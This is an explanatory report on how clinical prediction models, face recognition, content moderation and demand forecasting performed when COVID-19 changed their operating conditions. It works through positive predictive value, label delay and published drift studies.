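Nuclear plants have the best data on how often several components fail from the same cause. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates from American plants for 2006 to 2020. About 1.1% of failures among motor-driven pumps involve two pumps failing from the same cause. For environmental causes, which include fire, debris and extreme temperatures, the figure is about 3.5%. In the invented example, both safeguards fail on about 14% of the days when at least one does, a higher rate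 than in the pump data. But nuclear engineers have studied shared causes for decades and design against them, while a robotaxi company may not know that its remote assistants and the traffic lights depend on the same substation.

Data on common-cause failures are also becoming scarcer. American plants recorded about 33 a year from 1997 to 2001 and about 3 a year from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues expect it to make future estimates harder. Most industries that are adopting automated systems have no comparable database.

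### Why a fixed model's flags become less reliable

For a model that learned from data, statisticians describe changes in conditions as changes in probability. Let x be the model's inputs, such as a patient's temperature and pulse, and y the outcome, such as whether the patient has sepsis. P(y|x) is the probability of the outcome given those inputs. The three kinds of dataset shift are then:

- Covariate shift: P(x) changes, while P(y|x) stays the same.
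- Label shift: P(y) changes, while P(x|y) stays the same.
- Concept shift: P(y|x) changes.

If each condition in the risk formula groups together similar inputs, covariate shift changes the share of inputs in each condition, and concept shift changes the risk within a condition. Label shift can change both. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y)P(y)/P(x), so if sepsis becomes rarer, a patient with the same readings is less likely to have it, even though the readings sepsis produces haven't changed. A fixed model will still give the old probability.

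The effect is easiest to see in the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of a model's flags that are correct. It depends on three quantities. Sensitivity, s, is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. The false positive rate, f, is the share of all other patients whom it flags. Prevalence, π, is the share of patients who have the condition. Correct flags therefore make up sπ of all patients and false flags make up f(1 − π), which gives

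PPV = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

Take a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and apply it to 10,000 patients:

| Prevalence | Patients with the condition | Correct flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 5% | 500 | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 2% | 200 | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |

The model is the same in every row. As the condition becomes rarer, there are fewer correct flags, but the number of false ones barely changes. A nurse who used to find that nearly two in three flagged patients were sick now finds that one in four are, or one in seven if the condition is rarer still. Researchers measured falls in PPV at hospitals during COVID-19, though prevalence was not the only thing that changed there.

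A hospital can miss this if it relies on the AUROC, a common statistic that gives the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so it is the same in all four rows. Salako and Muhammad warn that it can be misleading when one outcome is much rarer than the other.

A higher PPV is not always an improvement. If prevalence doubles from 10% to 20%, PPV rises to 80%, but the number of patients the model misses also doubles, from 200 to 400. A shock can also raise the false positive rate, for example if a new virus gives many patients a fever without bacterial sepsis. If that rate rises to 10%, PPV at a prevalence of 2% is 14% instead of 25%.

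### Outcomes that arrive too late

To calculate the PPV, a hospital has to know which patients had the condition. Label delay is the time between making a prediction and learning whether it was right. For a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 30 days, this delay can be the full 30 days.

If infections double every four days, they grow about 180-fold in that time, so the newest predictions the hospital can fully check were made when the epidemic was less than 1% of its present size. A wave that peaks after four weeks will be declining before the hospital has complete results for even its first patients, and a blackout can be over in hours.

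Acting on a prediction can prevent the predicted outcome, which makes it hard to tell whether the prediction was right. Salako and Muhammad discuss a monitor that makes a vehicle brake. If nothing bad follows, that doesn't prove the braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if the vehicle hadn't braked, usually in a simulation, and the answer depends on how good the simulation is. Hospitals face the same difficulty when a nurse responds to an alarm and the patient recovers.

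The operating profile is much quicker to measure. Within minutes, a company can count how many of its vehicles are at dead traffic lights, without waiting to see whether any crash. If it already has a reasonable estimate of the risk in that condition, it can calculate the new average risk at once. This figure will be too low if the risk in that condition has also gone up, for instance because vehicles are queuing for remote assistants, but it will still be far better than the old average.

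### People also do worse in a shock

A 37-fold increase in risk may not be a clear reason to stop the service, because human drivers also have trouble with dead traffic lights and the baseline risk may have risen too.

Suppose human drivers cause 0.5 harmful events per million miles in ordinary conditions and 8 at dead traffic lights. With the same operating profile as the robotaxis, they average about 0.51 on a normal day and 3.5 in the blackout. The robotaxis average 0.11 and 4.06, so they are more than four times safer than people on a normal day but slightly more dangerous in the blackout. If the human rate at dead lights were 20, people would average 8.3 in the blackout and the robotaxis would still be about twice as safe. The result therefore depends on how well people drive at dead lights, which a company won't know if it has only compared overall averages.

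The profiles may not match either, because many people stay at home in a blackout or take a route they know. It would be fairer to compare the robotaxis with whatever would replace them that day, and some of their trips would not happen at all.

Rival systems can fail for the same reasons. Two robotaxi companies may use the same mobile network, and two hospital models may have been trained on similar records from before an epidemic. Switching from one to the other would then do little good.

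A fixed limit is also defensible, because a purely relative standard would allow a robotaxi to become 37 times more dangerous as long as human drivers did too, on a day when ambulances may already be struggling to get through. Denney and Pai measure their aircraft against a fixed target, such as one runway overrun in a million taxi operations, which stays the same in bad weather. But a purely fixed limit could force a hospital to switch off a warning tool that has become much worse, even if it still finds patients an exhausted night shift would miss.

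## Hospital prediction models during COVID-19

The alarm that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off in April 2020 was the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with the health-record software of Epic Systems, an American company. Many hospitals use the model, so Wong and colleagues could count its alerts at 24 hospitals in four American health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. An alert was a score of 6 or more, with at most one counted per patient per day.

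### More alerts from fewer patients

Each hospital's count starts from the week of its first COVID-19 patient. The last column below, calculated from the study's figures, gives the share of patients who would have triggered an alert if alerts had stayed at 953 a day while the number of patients fell.

| Time from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share alerting | Share if alerts had stayed at 953 |
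|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% | 14% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% | 14% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% | 15% |

Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the number of patients fell by 35%, daily alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with alerts more than doubled. Part of that doubling happened because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and people who come in for those are mostly well enough not to set off a sepsis alarm. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the share to only 14%. The rest of the rise, about six percentage points before rounding, came from 410 additional alerts a day, so the model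 must have rated the patients who stayed or newly arrived as sicker. Many of them were sicker, as more than a quarter of the people admitted to hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died.

The two effects also came at different times. After one week the share had risen slightly, but only because there were fewer patients, and nurses had no more alerts to answer than before. Alerts increased in the second and third weeks. Michigan paused the alarm three to four weeks after its first case, when daily alerts across the 24 hospitals were 43% to 55% above their old level. The increase was fairly consistent among large hospitals but varied a good deal among small ones.

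Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study does not show whether the extra alerts were wrong. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* calls the Michigan alerts "spurious", but the letter gives no figures. One of its co-authors chaired the committee that switched the model off, so this was the judgement of someone close to the decision. The virus causes fever without bacterial sepsis, so it could plausibly have produced many false alerts. But a good share of the alerts may have correctly identified patients in danger, and there may have been too many such patients.

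Correct alerts can overwhelm a short-staffed ward just as false ones can, so the difference between them matters less for a safety case than it seems. Even an accurate alert may also lead to the wrong response, as Wong and colleagues point out. A nurse who answers a sepsis alert usually begins a routine designed for bacterial infection, including antibiotics, which do nothing against a virus.

Switching off the alarm also removed the automatic warning for patients who did have bacterial sepsis. Neither publication reports what happened to them.

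### When the outcome becomes rarer

A much larger American study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), did measure accuracy. It examined Care Assessment Needs, an algorithm the Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate each patient's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. The study covered 27.8 million yearly observations of 7.2 million veterans. The researchers took one score for each veteran each December from 2016 to 2020, then checked whether the veteran had been hospitalized or had died by the following March. The health service had trained the model on 2016 records and put it into use in 2019, so the researchers recalculated the scores for every year with the same fixed formula. They treated the 10% of veterans with the highest scores as flagged.

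No measure changed significantly between the 2016 and 2018 scores. By the 2020 scores, the model's positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct, had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, which amounts to about 18,300 more false positives. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients, was stable throughout.

PPV fell mainly because the outcome became rarer. According to the study's published rates, 3.76% of veterans went into hospital or died in the first year, and the model flagged 48.4% of them and 8.5% of everyone else. In the last year, only 2.97% went into hospital or died. Combining that lower rate with the first year's sensitivity and false positive rate gives a PPV of 14.9%, so the change in the outcome rate alone explains about 3.4 of the 4.0 points.

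Most of the remainder comes from the rule of always flagging the top 10%. When fewer people are going to fall ill, more of those flagged will stay well. With the share flagged held at 10% and the sensitivity at its 2016 level, the expected PPV is 14.4%, almost exactly what Kolla and colleagues measured. The model still ranked patients properly, so checking its ranking would not have revealed this fault.

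It is less clear how much of the fall the pandemic caused. The biggest single step, from 18.4% to 15.7%, came between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019. The outcomes for December 2019 run only to March 2020, and the share of veterans with the outcome was already a fifth lower than a year before. The pandemic began to empty American hospitals around the middle of March, so it could have affected only about two of the thirteen weeks. Even if every admission and death had stopped for those two weeks, the total would have dropped by only about 15%, so something else must have lowered the recorded rate that winter. Kolla and colleagues say that better data and revised diagnostic criteria can change such a rate, but they don't identify a cause here.

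The next step, from 15.7% to 14.3%, clearly falls within the pandemic and amounts to about 7,100 more false positives. A little over half of this drop came from the outcome becoming rarer. The rest came from a fall in sensitivity from 50.2% to 48.0%, which is small enough to be due to chance.

It is also somewhat unclear what a false positive means in such a period. A veteran who received a high score and was seriously ill in January 2021 but stayed away from hospital counts as a false positive, although the score was arguably right. The same problem arose in the invented example of a hospital with a full intensive care unit. In both cases, the shock changed what the outcome recorded as well as how often it happened.

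Nineteen of the model's inputs had shifted by the end, including office visits, telephone consultations, hospital stays and blood results. Most of them shifted during the pandemic. The researchers removed the shifted inputs and retrained the model, but this did not reduce the drift, which makes sense if the rarer outcome was the main cause.

One of the health service's quality measures is the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit, which focuses on comfort and symptoms. This share barely changed, from 2.9% for the 2018 scores to 2.8% for the 2020 scores. But among the flagged veterans who received such a visit, the share who were false positives rose from 61% to 69%, an increase that a manager looking only at the quality measure would have missed.

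### When the patients change but the outcome does not

The PPV can also fall when the outcome is as common as before. At the university hospital of the Technical University of Munich, about 1% of surgical patients died in hospital both before the pandemic and during its first wave. In *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict these deaths from information available before the operation, using a neural network and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

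The XGBoost model's AUROC was 0.951 on patients from before April 2020 and 0.914 on patients from April and May 2020. Many hospitals would accept a model with either figure. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV (precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every threshold, fell by about half, from 0.144 to 0.074.

The results at a single threshold show how both can be true. The model flagged 72% of the patients who died before the first wave and 77% during it, a difference well within chance. But the share of survivors it flagged rose from 7.3% to 10.6%. Among 10,000 patients with 100 deaths, this means about 1,050 false alarms instead of about 720. Moving a few survivors in every hundred up the ranking barely changes the AUROC, but staff have to respond to about 45% more false alarms, and the PPV drops from 8.6% to 6.7%.

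The surviving patients differed from earlier survivors. With planned operations postponed, emergencies rose from 18% to 23% of surgical admissions. The patients were older, and anaesthetists rated more of them as having severe disease. Most of them survived, but they resembled the patients who had previously died. In terms of the risk formula, the hospital was seeing more of the cases that the model had always predicted less accurately.

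In a follow-up, *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, the same group (Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this was a peculiarity of one model. They used software to build 269 models of several types automatically. The models' average AUROC fell from 0.92 in January to March 2020 to 0.87 in April and May, and their average area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.07. Nearly all the models got worse, even though they relied on quite different information. Only eight inputs were among the 100 most important for the best model of every type.

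These results are less solid than the number of models suggests. Both Munich studies tested their models on the same 2,251 patients from April and May 2020, of whom 22 died, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The 269 models also did unusually well in early 2020. On the validation data from 2014 to 2019, their average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.12. The fall from there to 0.07 is about 40%, compared with the 69% that Kagerbauer and colleagues report. That is still a large fall, and almost every model got worse.

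PPV changed in the opposite direction in the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital, in England. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, trained a model there to predict, when a patient first sees a triage nurse, whether the hospital will admit them. The AUROC fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it, but the average precision rose. People with minor injuries had stopped walking in, so a larger share of those who came needed a bed, and a prediction of admission was more often right for that reason alone.

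Duckworth and colleagues warn that this improvement is misleading. When they set the model to catch 75% of admissions in both periods, it gave a false alarm for a larger share of the patients who went home. A hospital that followed only the PPV would have concluded that the model was getting better.

At Southampton, the pandemic changed the records as well as the patients. At first the department's software had no category for COVID-19, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult". The hospital added the category later, but a model trained before the pandemic would treat it as missing information.

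### A model whose ranking got worse

In Veterans' clinics, Munich and Southampton, the models still ranked patients about as well as before, or somewhat less well. Ranking worsened much more in Linz, Austria, where the task was to detect the new disease itself. *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* (Roland, Böck and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained to tell from routine blood tests whether a patient had COVID-19. Such a model could have screened everyone in a hospital at almost no cost.

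In the easiest of three tests, which used patients held out at random from the combined 2019 and 2020 data, the models' best AUROC was 0.97. The best result fell to 0.92 when the test included only 2020 patients whom the hospital had checked for the virus. When the models were trained on data up to October 2020 and tested on November and December, the best AUROC was 0.81.

Only the last of these drops is evidence that conditions changed during the pandemic. The easiest test included tens of thousands of patients from 2019, who could not have had COVID-19 and were never suspected of it, so they were fairly easy to tell apart from infected patients. The patients in the middle test were more alike, since many uninfected patients had symptoms that suggested the virus. The last drop, from 0.92 to 0.81, came from testing on patients from a couple of months later. Roland and colleagues list new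 variants, new testing methods and the course of the epidemic as possible reasons, but do not separate their effects.

As in Southampton, the precision-recall area moved the other way. For the XGBoost model it rose from 0.56 in the easiest test to 0.71 in the hardest, because the share of infected patients in the sample was 1% in the easiest test and 32% in the hardest. The performance of the same team's models for predicting which COVID-19 patients would die declined less over the same months, with a best AUROC of 0.88 on random splits and 0.86 on later patients.

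Roland and colleagues point out that most earlier studies of this kind had used random splits. A hospital that based a safety case on a random split in October 2020 would have claimed performance of 0.92 or 0.97, but by Christmas it would have seen something closer to 0.81. The safety case would have used genuine evidence but relied on the already false assumption that later patients resemble earlier ones.

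### Whether changes in training helped

Before the pandemic data came in, Kagerbauer and colleagues tried three simple ways of training models to cope better with change, but none prevented the decline. The three methods were giving older records less weight, using only the last six months of 2019, and putting all the numerical inputs on a common scale. Using only six months of data also left just 11,161 training cases, and most of the models became less precise even on patients from before the pandemic.

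This is not surprising for a sudden shock. Recent data help when conditions change gradually, because the latest records are then most like what comes next, but records from December 2019 were no more like April 2020 than records from 2015 were.

The alternative is to wait for the first data from the shock and retrain. Andonov and colleagues did this with first-wave patients and found that the retrained models performed worse than the originals once the wave had passed. In the summer of 2020, the original XGBoost model had recovered to an AUROC of 0.931, while the retrained one had an AUROC of 0.907 and about a third of the original's area under the precision-recall curve. The retrained neural network had an AUROC of 0.747, against 0.907 for the original. They conclude that hospitals should avoid retraining too early and run the old and new models side by side for a while.

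The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. First-wave patients made up only about 2% of the retraining data, a small change to have such a large effect. The retrained models were already weaker on validation data from their own training period, where the neural network had an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.942 for the original. Part of the difference may therefore come from an unlucky training run. There were also very few deaths to test on, and the confidence interval for the retrained XGBoost model's sensitivity after the first wave runs from 19% to 75%. By the second wave, that model was doing as well as the original.

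In Linz, by contrast, frequent retraining and giving more weight to recent patients both improved the predictions. Two things probably explain the difference. The Linz hospital had far more data to learn from, with 291 infected cases by the end of October 2020 and another 785 in the next two months, compared with Munich's 22 deaths. The change in Linz also lasted, at least for the period studied, whereas Munich's operating theatres mostly returned to normal within months. A hospital has to decide whether to retrain before it knows whether a change will last. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the earlier problem of noticing that a harmful change has happened.

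### An old score for a new disease

Some hospitals used an existing model for a purpose its makers had not planned. The Epic Deterioration Index, from the same company as the sepsis alarm, estimates whether a hospital patient is about to get much worse. When COVID-19 arrived, doctors needed to know which infected patients would end up in intensive care, and the index was already on their screens. *Development and Validation of the COVID-19 Hospitalized Patient Deterioration Index* (2023) points out that Epic had not developed its index to predict respiratory deterioration in these patients, and presents a separate one built for that purpose.

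Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients*, tested the original index on people with COVID-19. It ranked patients well by risk and could identify small groups at high or low risk. It was much less useful as an early warning because its sensitivity was low, and a threshold high enough to make the warnings believable missed too many of the patients who later deteriorated. Even in the low-risk group, whose scores had stayed below a low cut-off for the first 48 hours, about one patient in ten later got seriously worse. A doctor could use that result to help decide whom to watch less closely, but not to send someone home without further assessment.

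COVID-19 accounted for only part of the index's weakness. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) examined more than five million of the index's predictions for 13,737 hospital patients in general, not just those with COVID-19. The index ranked risk acceptably when each prediction was assessed separately, but poorly when each hospital stay was assessed as a whole, which is closer to what a ward needs to know. A hospital that blamed the index's weaknesses on the pandemic might therefore have gone back to trusting it afterwards without good reason.

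Someone chose to use the index for COVID-19 patients, just as someone chose to reuse Ariane 4's navigation system. In March 2020, anyone could easily ask whether the old evidence still applied, but nobody had the data to answer. A hospital could still have treated the index's score as unproven for these patients and shown it to doctors without setting any rule for acting on it.

### Models that stayed stable

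Not every model got worse. In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) followed a model in Amsterdam that predicts whether a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will come back positive. It is meant to spare low-risk patients an unnecessary test. From October 2021 to September 2022 its average AUROC was 0.78, in the middle of the 0.75 to 0.81 range from earlier studies. About 11% of the patients had COVID-19, which was absent from the model's training data. The share of patients admitted to the hospital went outside its normal range during the year, but all the measures of accuracy stayed within theirs.

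This is good evidence that the model could keep working while COVID-19 was a continuing part of hospital life. It is weaker evidence about a sudden shock, because the study began about a year and a half after the first wave. With roughly 250 visits a month, of which about 34 had a positive result, the monthly AUROC varied between 0.68 and 0.86 without counting as unusual, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed for months. The model also ran in the background, where doctors could not see it, so the study could not show whether they would have found its advice useful or tiresome. Schinkel and colleagues are unsure that the model would stay accurate if the rate of positive cultures changed quickly.

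The strongest counter-evidence covers the first wave as well. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at a community hospital in Nürtingen and a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen, both in Germany. They trained the models on data from earlier years and tested them on data up to 2021. No AUROC changed significantly from year to year. At the heart centre, the share of hospital stays with a sepsis alert was 12.8% in 2019, 12.5% in 2020 and 12.8% in 2021. They report no surge of alerts during the pandemic and no loss of usefulness for clinical decisions.

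These figures show that COVID-19 did not break sepsis models everywhere. But they are yearly averages, which can hide a problem like Michigan's that built up within a month. If the share of stays with an alert at the heart centre had doubled for four weeks, the yearly figure would have risen only from 12.8% to about 13.8%. The researchers also ran the models on old records and judged them at the end of each stay, using all the information accumulated by then, which is much more than a nurse on the ward has. Several of the researchers work for Dedalus, which develops such models.

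Nürtingen's figures are less reassuring than the summary. Sepsis was as common there in 2021 as in 2018, at about 1.7% of stays, and the AUROC was nearly the same. But the share of stays with a sepsis alert rose every year, from 11.9% to 17.2%. Even if the model had caught every case, at most about 14% of stays with an alert could have involved sepsis in 2018, and about 10% in 2021. The rise started before the pandemic, and Cabanillas Silva and colleagues attribute it to longer patient records with more observations. COVID-19 was therefore probably not the main cause, but the pattern is the same, in that the model ranked patients about as well as before while alerts became more frequent.

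### Why the ranking often survived

Put side by side, the studies divide fairly clearly by what the researchers measured.

| Model | Ranking (AUROC) | Effect on the people using it |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm, 24 American hospitals | Not measured | 43% more alerts a day within weeks |
| Veterans' risk score | Stable | PPV down from 18.3% to 14.3%, partly before the pandemic |
| Deaths after surgery, Munich (XGBoost) | 0.951 to 0.914 | PPV down from 8.6% to 6.7% |
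| Emergency admissions, Southampton | 0.856 to 0.826 | Higher PPV, but more false alarms among patients sent home |
| COVID-19 diagnosis, Linz | 0.92 to 0.81 | Model not in routine use |
| Blood cultures, Amsterdam | Stable | Doctors did not see the results |
| Sepsis, Nürtingen | Stable | Share of stays with an alert up from 11.9% to 17.2% over three years |

A ranking compares patients with one another, and most signs that one patient is doing worse than another, such as low blood pressure and fast breathing, are the same in an epidemic as outside it. But the number of patients above a fixed threshold depends on who is in the hospital that week, and the pandemic changed that. Linz is the exception, which is consistent with this explanation because its model had to learn the signs of a disease whose variants, tests and typical patients were still changing.

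A safety case therefore needs separate evidence for claims about ranking and claims about workload. In the invented hospital with the early-warning tool, a test report with a high AUROC would still have described the tool fairly through the spring of 2020. But it would not have supported the claim that an outreach nurse sees every flagged patient within 30 minutes, or the unstated assumption of nine flags a shift. Both depend on counts the hospital already has on the day, such as the numbers of patients, alerts and nurses. Michigan's nurses had complained about the alerts before anyone published a figure for them.

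## Other automated systems during COVID-19

Outside hospitals, the pandemic affected automated systems mainly through people's responses to it. Travellers wore masks, technology companies sent staff home and airlines parked their aircraft. Together, these changes undermined assumptions about population, human backup, use and the comparison baseline.

### Faces behind masks

Before 2020, developers of face recognition could usually assume that the whole face would be visible. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already held many companies' algorithms for its regular accuracy tests, so it could measure the effect of masks within months. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, ran 89 pre-pandemic algorithms on 6.2 million images of a million people. They drew masks digitally on photographs from US border crossings and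 compared each masked photograph with an unmasked one from an immigration application, much as a passport gate would.

When set to accept no more than one impostor in 100,000, the best face recognition algorithms wrongly rejected about 0.3% of people without masks and about 5% of people whose masks came up near the eyes. Some other algorithms that wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of unmasked people rejected between 20% and 50% of masked people. For the median algorithm, a mask with typical coverage of the nose multiplied the rate of wrongful rejection by about 25, and a mask worn below the nose multiplied it by 10.

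The usual remedy for a false rejection is to try again, which would cut a 5% failure rate to 0.25% if the two attempts were independent. But Ngan and colleagues point out that a second attempt may not help if the mask itself is the problem. The failure rate would then stay close to 5%.

When only one of the two photographs showed a mask, these algorithms usually made slightly fewer false matches, so masks did not make them easier to fool. But both photographs may show masks if an airport photographs passengers at check-in and compares them with that picture at the gate. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, found that most algorithms then made 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same setting. An impostor's chance of passing would rise from one in 100,000 to between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. The airport would probably not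 notice, because many algorithms also rejected fewer genuine passengers when both pictures showed masks.

The November report added 65 algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March 2020. Their median error rate with masks was about 25% lower than before, and a few developers had cut their error rates by as much as a factor of ten. The best algorithms still rejected 2.4% to 5% of masked people, roughly the same error rate as the best algorithms of mid-2017 had on unmasked faces.

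Digital masks all fit well and have no patterns, so testing with real masks was a useful check. The US Department of Homeland Security tested 60 combinations of cameras and algorithms on 582 volunteers who wore a variety of masks. According to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS finds facial recognition tech in COVID-19 mask wearers up to 96%* (2021), the median combination identified about 93% of people without masks and 77% with them, while the best combination's rate fell from nearly 100% to 96%.

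Algorithms have improved a great deal since. In December 2023 the best one in NIST's continuing test rejected 0.60% of masked people and 0.13% of unmasked people, according to *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a summary by Neurotechnology, whose own algorithm ranked third with masks. But not all commercial products kept up. *Mask-up* (2024) describes a harder test, in which each system had to match a masked face to the right person among many unmasked photographs. Amazon's system was right 88% to 92% of the time, while Microsoft's Azure and Face++ had very low accuracy. A buyer who relied on the best published result could therefore badly misjudge the system they had installed.

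For most people this was an inconvenience, since a traveller could lower the mask or show a passport to an officer. Lowering a mask in a queue also carried some risk of infection, which was one reason for the government's test.

### Moderation without reviewers

YouTube's software flags videos that may break the site's rules, and people normally decide what to do with them. Every quarter these reviewers overrule the software and clear millions of flagged videos. In March 2020 YouTube sent many reviewers home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* explains that the company chose to let the software remove more videos by itself, which meant taking down more harmless ones. The alternative was to limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could check, which would have left more harmful videos up.

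YouTube's removals rose from 5.6 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 11.4 million in the second, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Tubefilter (2020) gives 6.1 million for the first quarter, but YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled fits the lower figure. Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000. YouTube reversed its decision in 25% of appeals in the first quarter and 50% in the second, when it restored 161,000 videos.

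Only about 3% of removals led to an appeal in either quarter, and people whose videos broke no rule were presumably more likely to appeal, so these figures do not mean that half of the removals were wrong. The share of all removals that YouTube reversed on appeal rose from about 0.7% to 1.4%. The real error rate was probably higher than that, because some people with a good case never appealed, but nobody outside the company can say by how much. YouTube said it had accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

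YouTube also limited the harm from mistaken removals. Normally a removal can bring a "strike" against the person who posted the video, and YouTube closes accounts that get enough strikes. During this period it stopped issuing strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. It assigned extra staff to appeals, and by September it was bringing reviewers back.

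Facebook, which owns Instagram, also sent its reviewers home in March. Its automated removals of hate speech rose sharply, but it relied heavily on people to judge posts about suicide and self-injury, and it acted on far fewer of those posts. The table shows how many pieces of content the company acted on, using figures from Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*; Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*; and Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*.

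| Content | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |

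Instagram's self-injury figure fell by 79% and then returned to its old level as the company restored some of its reviewing capacity. This is good evidence that the missing reviewers caused the fall. Rosen, Facebook's vice-president for integrity, gave the same explanation at the time. The equivalent figure for Facebook itself is weaker evidence. It fell from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million and then 911,000, but the reviewers left only in March, so most of the first and larger drop must have had another cause. The rise in hate speech removals had more to do with new software for Spanish, Arabic and other languages than with the missing staff.

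Facebook could not always offer appeals either. On Instagram, it restored 16,200 posts on appeal in the first quarter that had been removed for child nudity or exploitation. In the second quarter, when no appeals were available, it restored 10 posts in that category, according to EFF, an American digital-rights group. Instagram removed about half as many posts in the second quarter as in the first, so at the same error rate it would have had roughly 8,000 to restore. Judging the system by restorations alone would have made it seem almost error-free.

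The company also stopped estimating how often users saw violent images or adult nudity, because it had prioritized removing harmful content over measuring it. The same staff shortage that weakened the safeguard also made it harder for the company to measure the damage.

Video-makers lost money and audiences because of YouTube's choice, and some of the removed videos may have mattered to others. EFF warns that automated systems often remove recordings of war crimes. The possible harm on Instagram was more serious, since posts that encourage self-injury may have stayed up longer. But none of these figures shows how many people saw such posts or whether anyone was harmed.

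### Demand forecasts and bank models

Electricity companies forecast demand to plan how much to generate. EDF, the main French supplier, uses generalized additive models, which add together the separate effects of factors such as temperature and time of day. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020) gives their usual error as around 1%. A lockdown disrupts the pattern of use that these models rely on, because offices and factories close on days when they would normally be open.

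*Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) estimates that lockdown reduced electricity demand by 5.6 gigawatts in France and 3.3 in Germany. French demand averages about 54 gigawatts over a year, so a forecast based only on weather and the calendar would have been roughly 10% too high, about ten times the usual error. Next-day forecasts can be more accurate because they also use the latest demand figures.

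Those figures arrive within hours, which makes retraining much easier than in a hospital that has to wait 30 days to learn whether a patient died. The French researchers adjusted the existing model with each new observation, which reduced the error considerably compared with leaving it fixed. But French demand returned almost to its old level soon after the restrictions ended, so a model that had fully learned the lockdown would then have made forecasts that were too low. When the 2024 study gave its forecasting model the exact lockdown dates in hindsight, the average error for France fell, but another version without the dates still did better.

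Later work on forecasting often leaves out the difficult period. *Automated Deep Learning for Load Forecasting* (2024) tests its models on the year to March 2020 because it was the last stable year before the lockdowns and the energy crisis. This is a fair way to compare models meant for stable conditions, but a network operator who used the resulting accuracy in a safety case would be relying on a test year chosen for its stability.

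The forecasting errors mostly cost money. An operator that overestimates demand has more generation than it needs, which is less dangerous than having too little. However, very low demand can make a grid's voltage harder to control.

Banks had a similar problem with models that learned from customers' past behaviour. Finextra reported that more than a third of the banks the Bank of England surveyed in 2020 said the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse. The 26 banks in the survey held around 88% of all UK bank assets, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*. However, a third of 26 is only about nine banks, and the survey recorded their own opinions rather than measured errors. A model that misjudges who can repay a loan may harm both the bank and the customer, but the survey cannot show whether either was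 harmed.

### Aircraft that stopped flying

An aircraft's maintenance schedule is based on a certain pattern of use. In spring 2020 airlines parked thousands of jets, and some developed faults because they were standing still.

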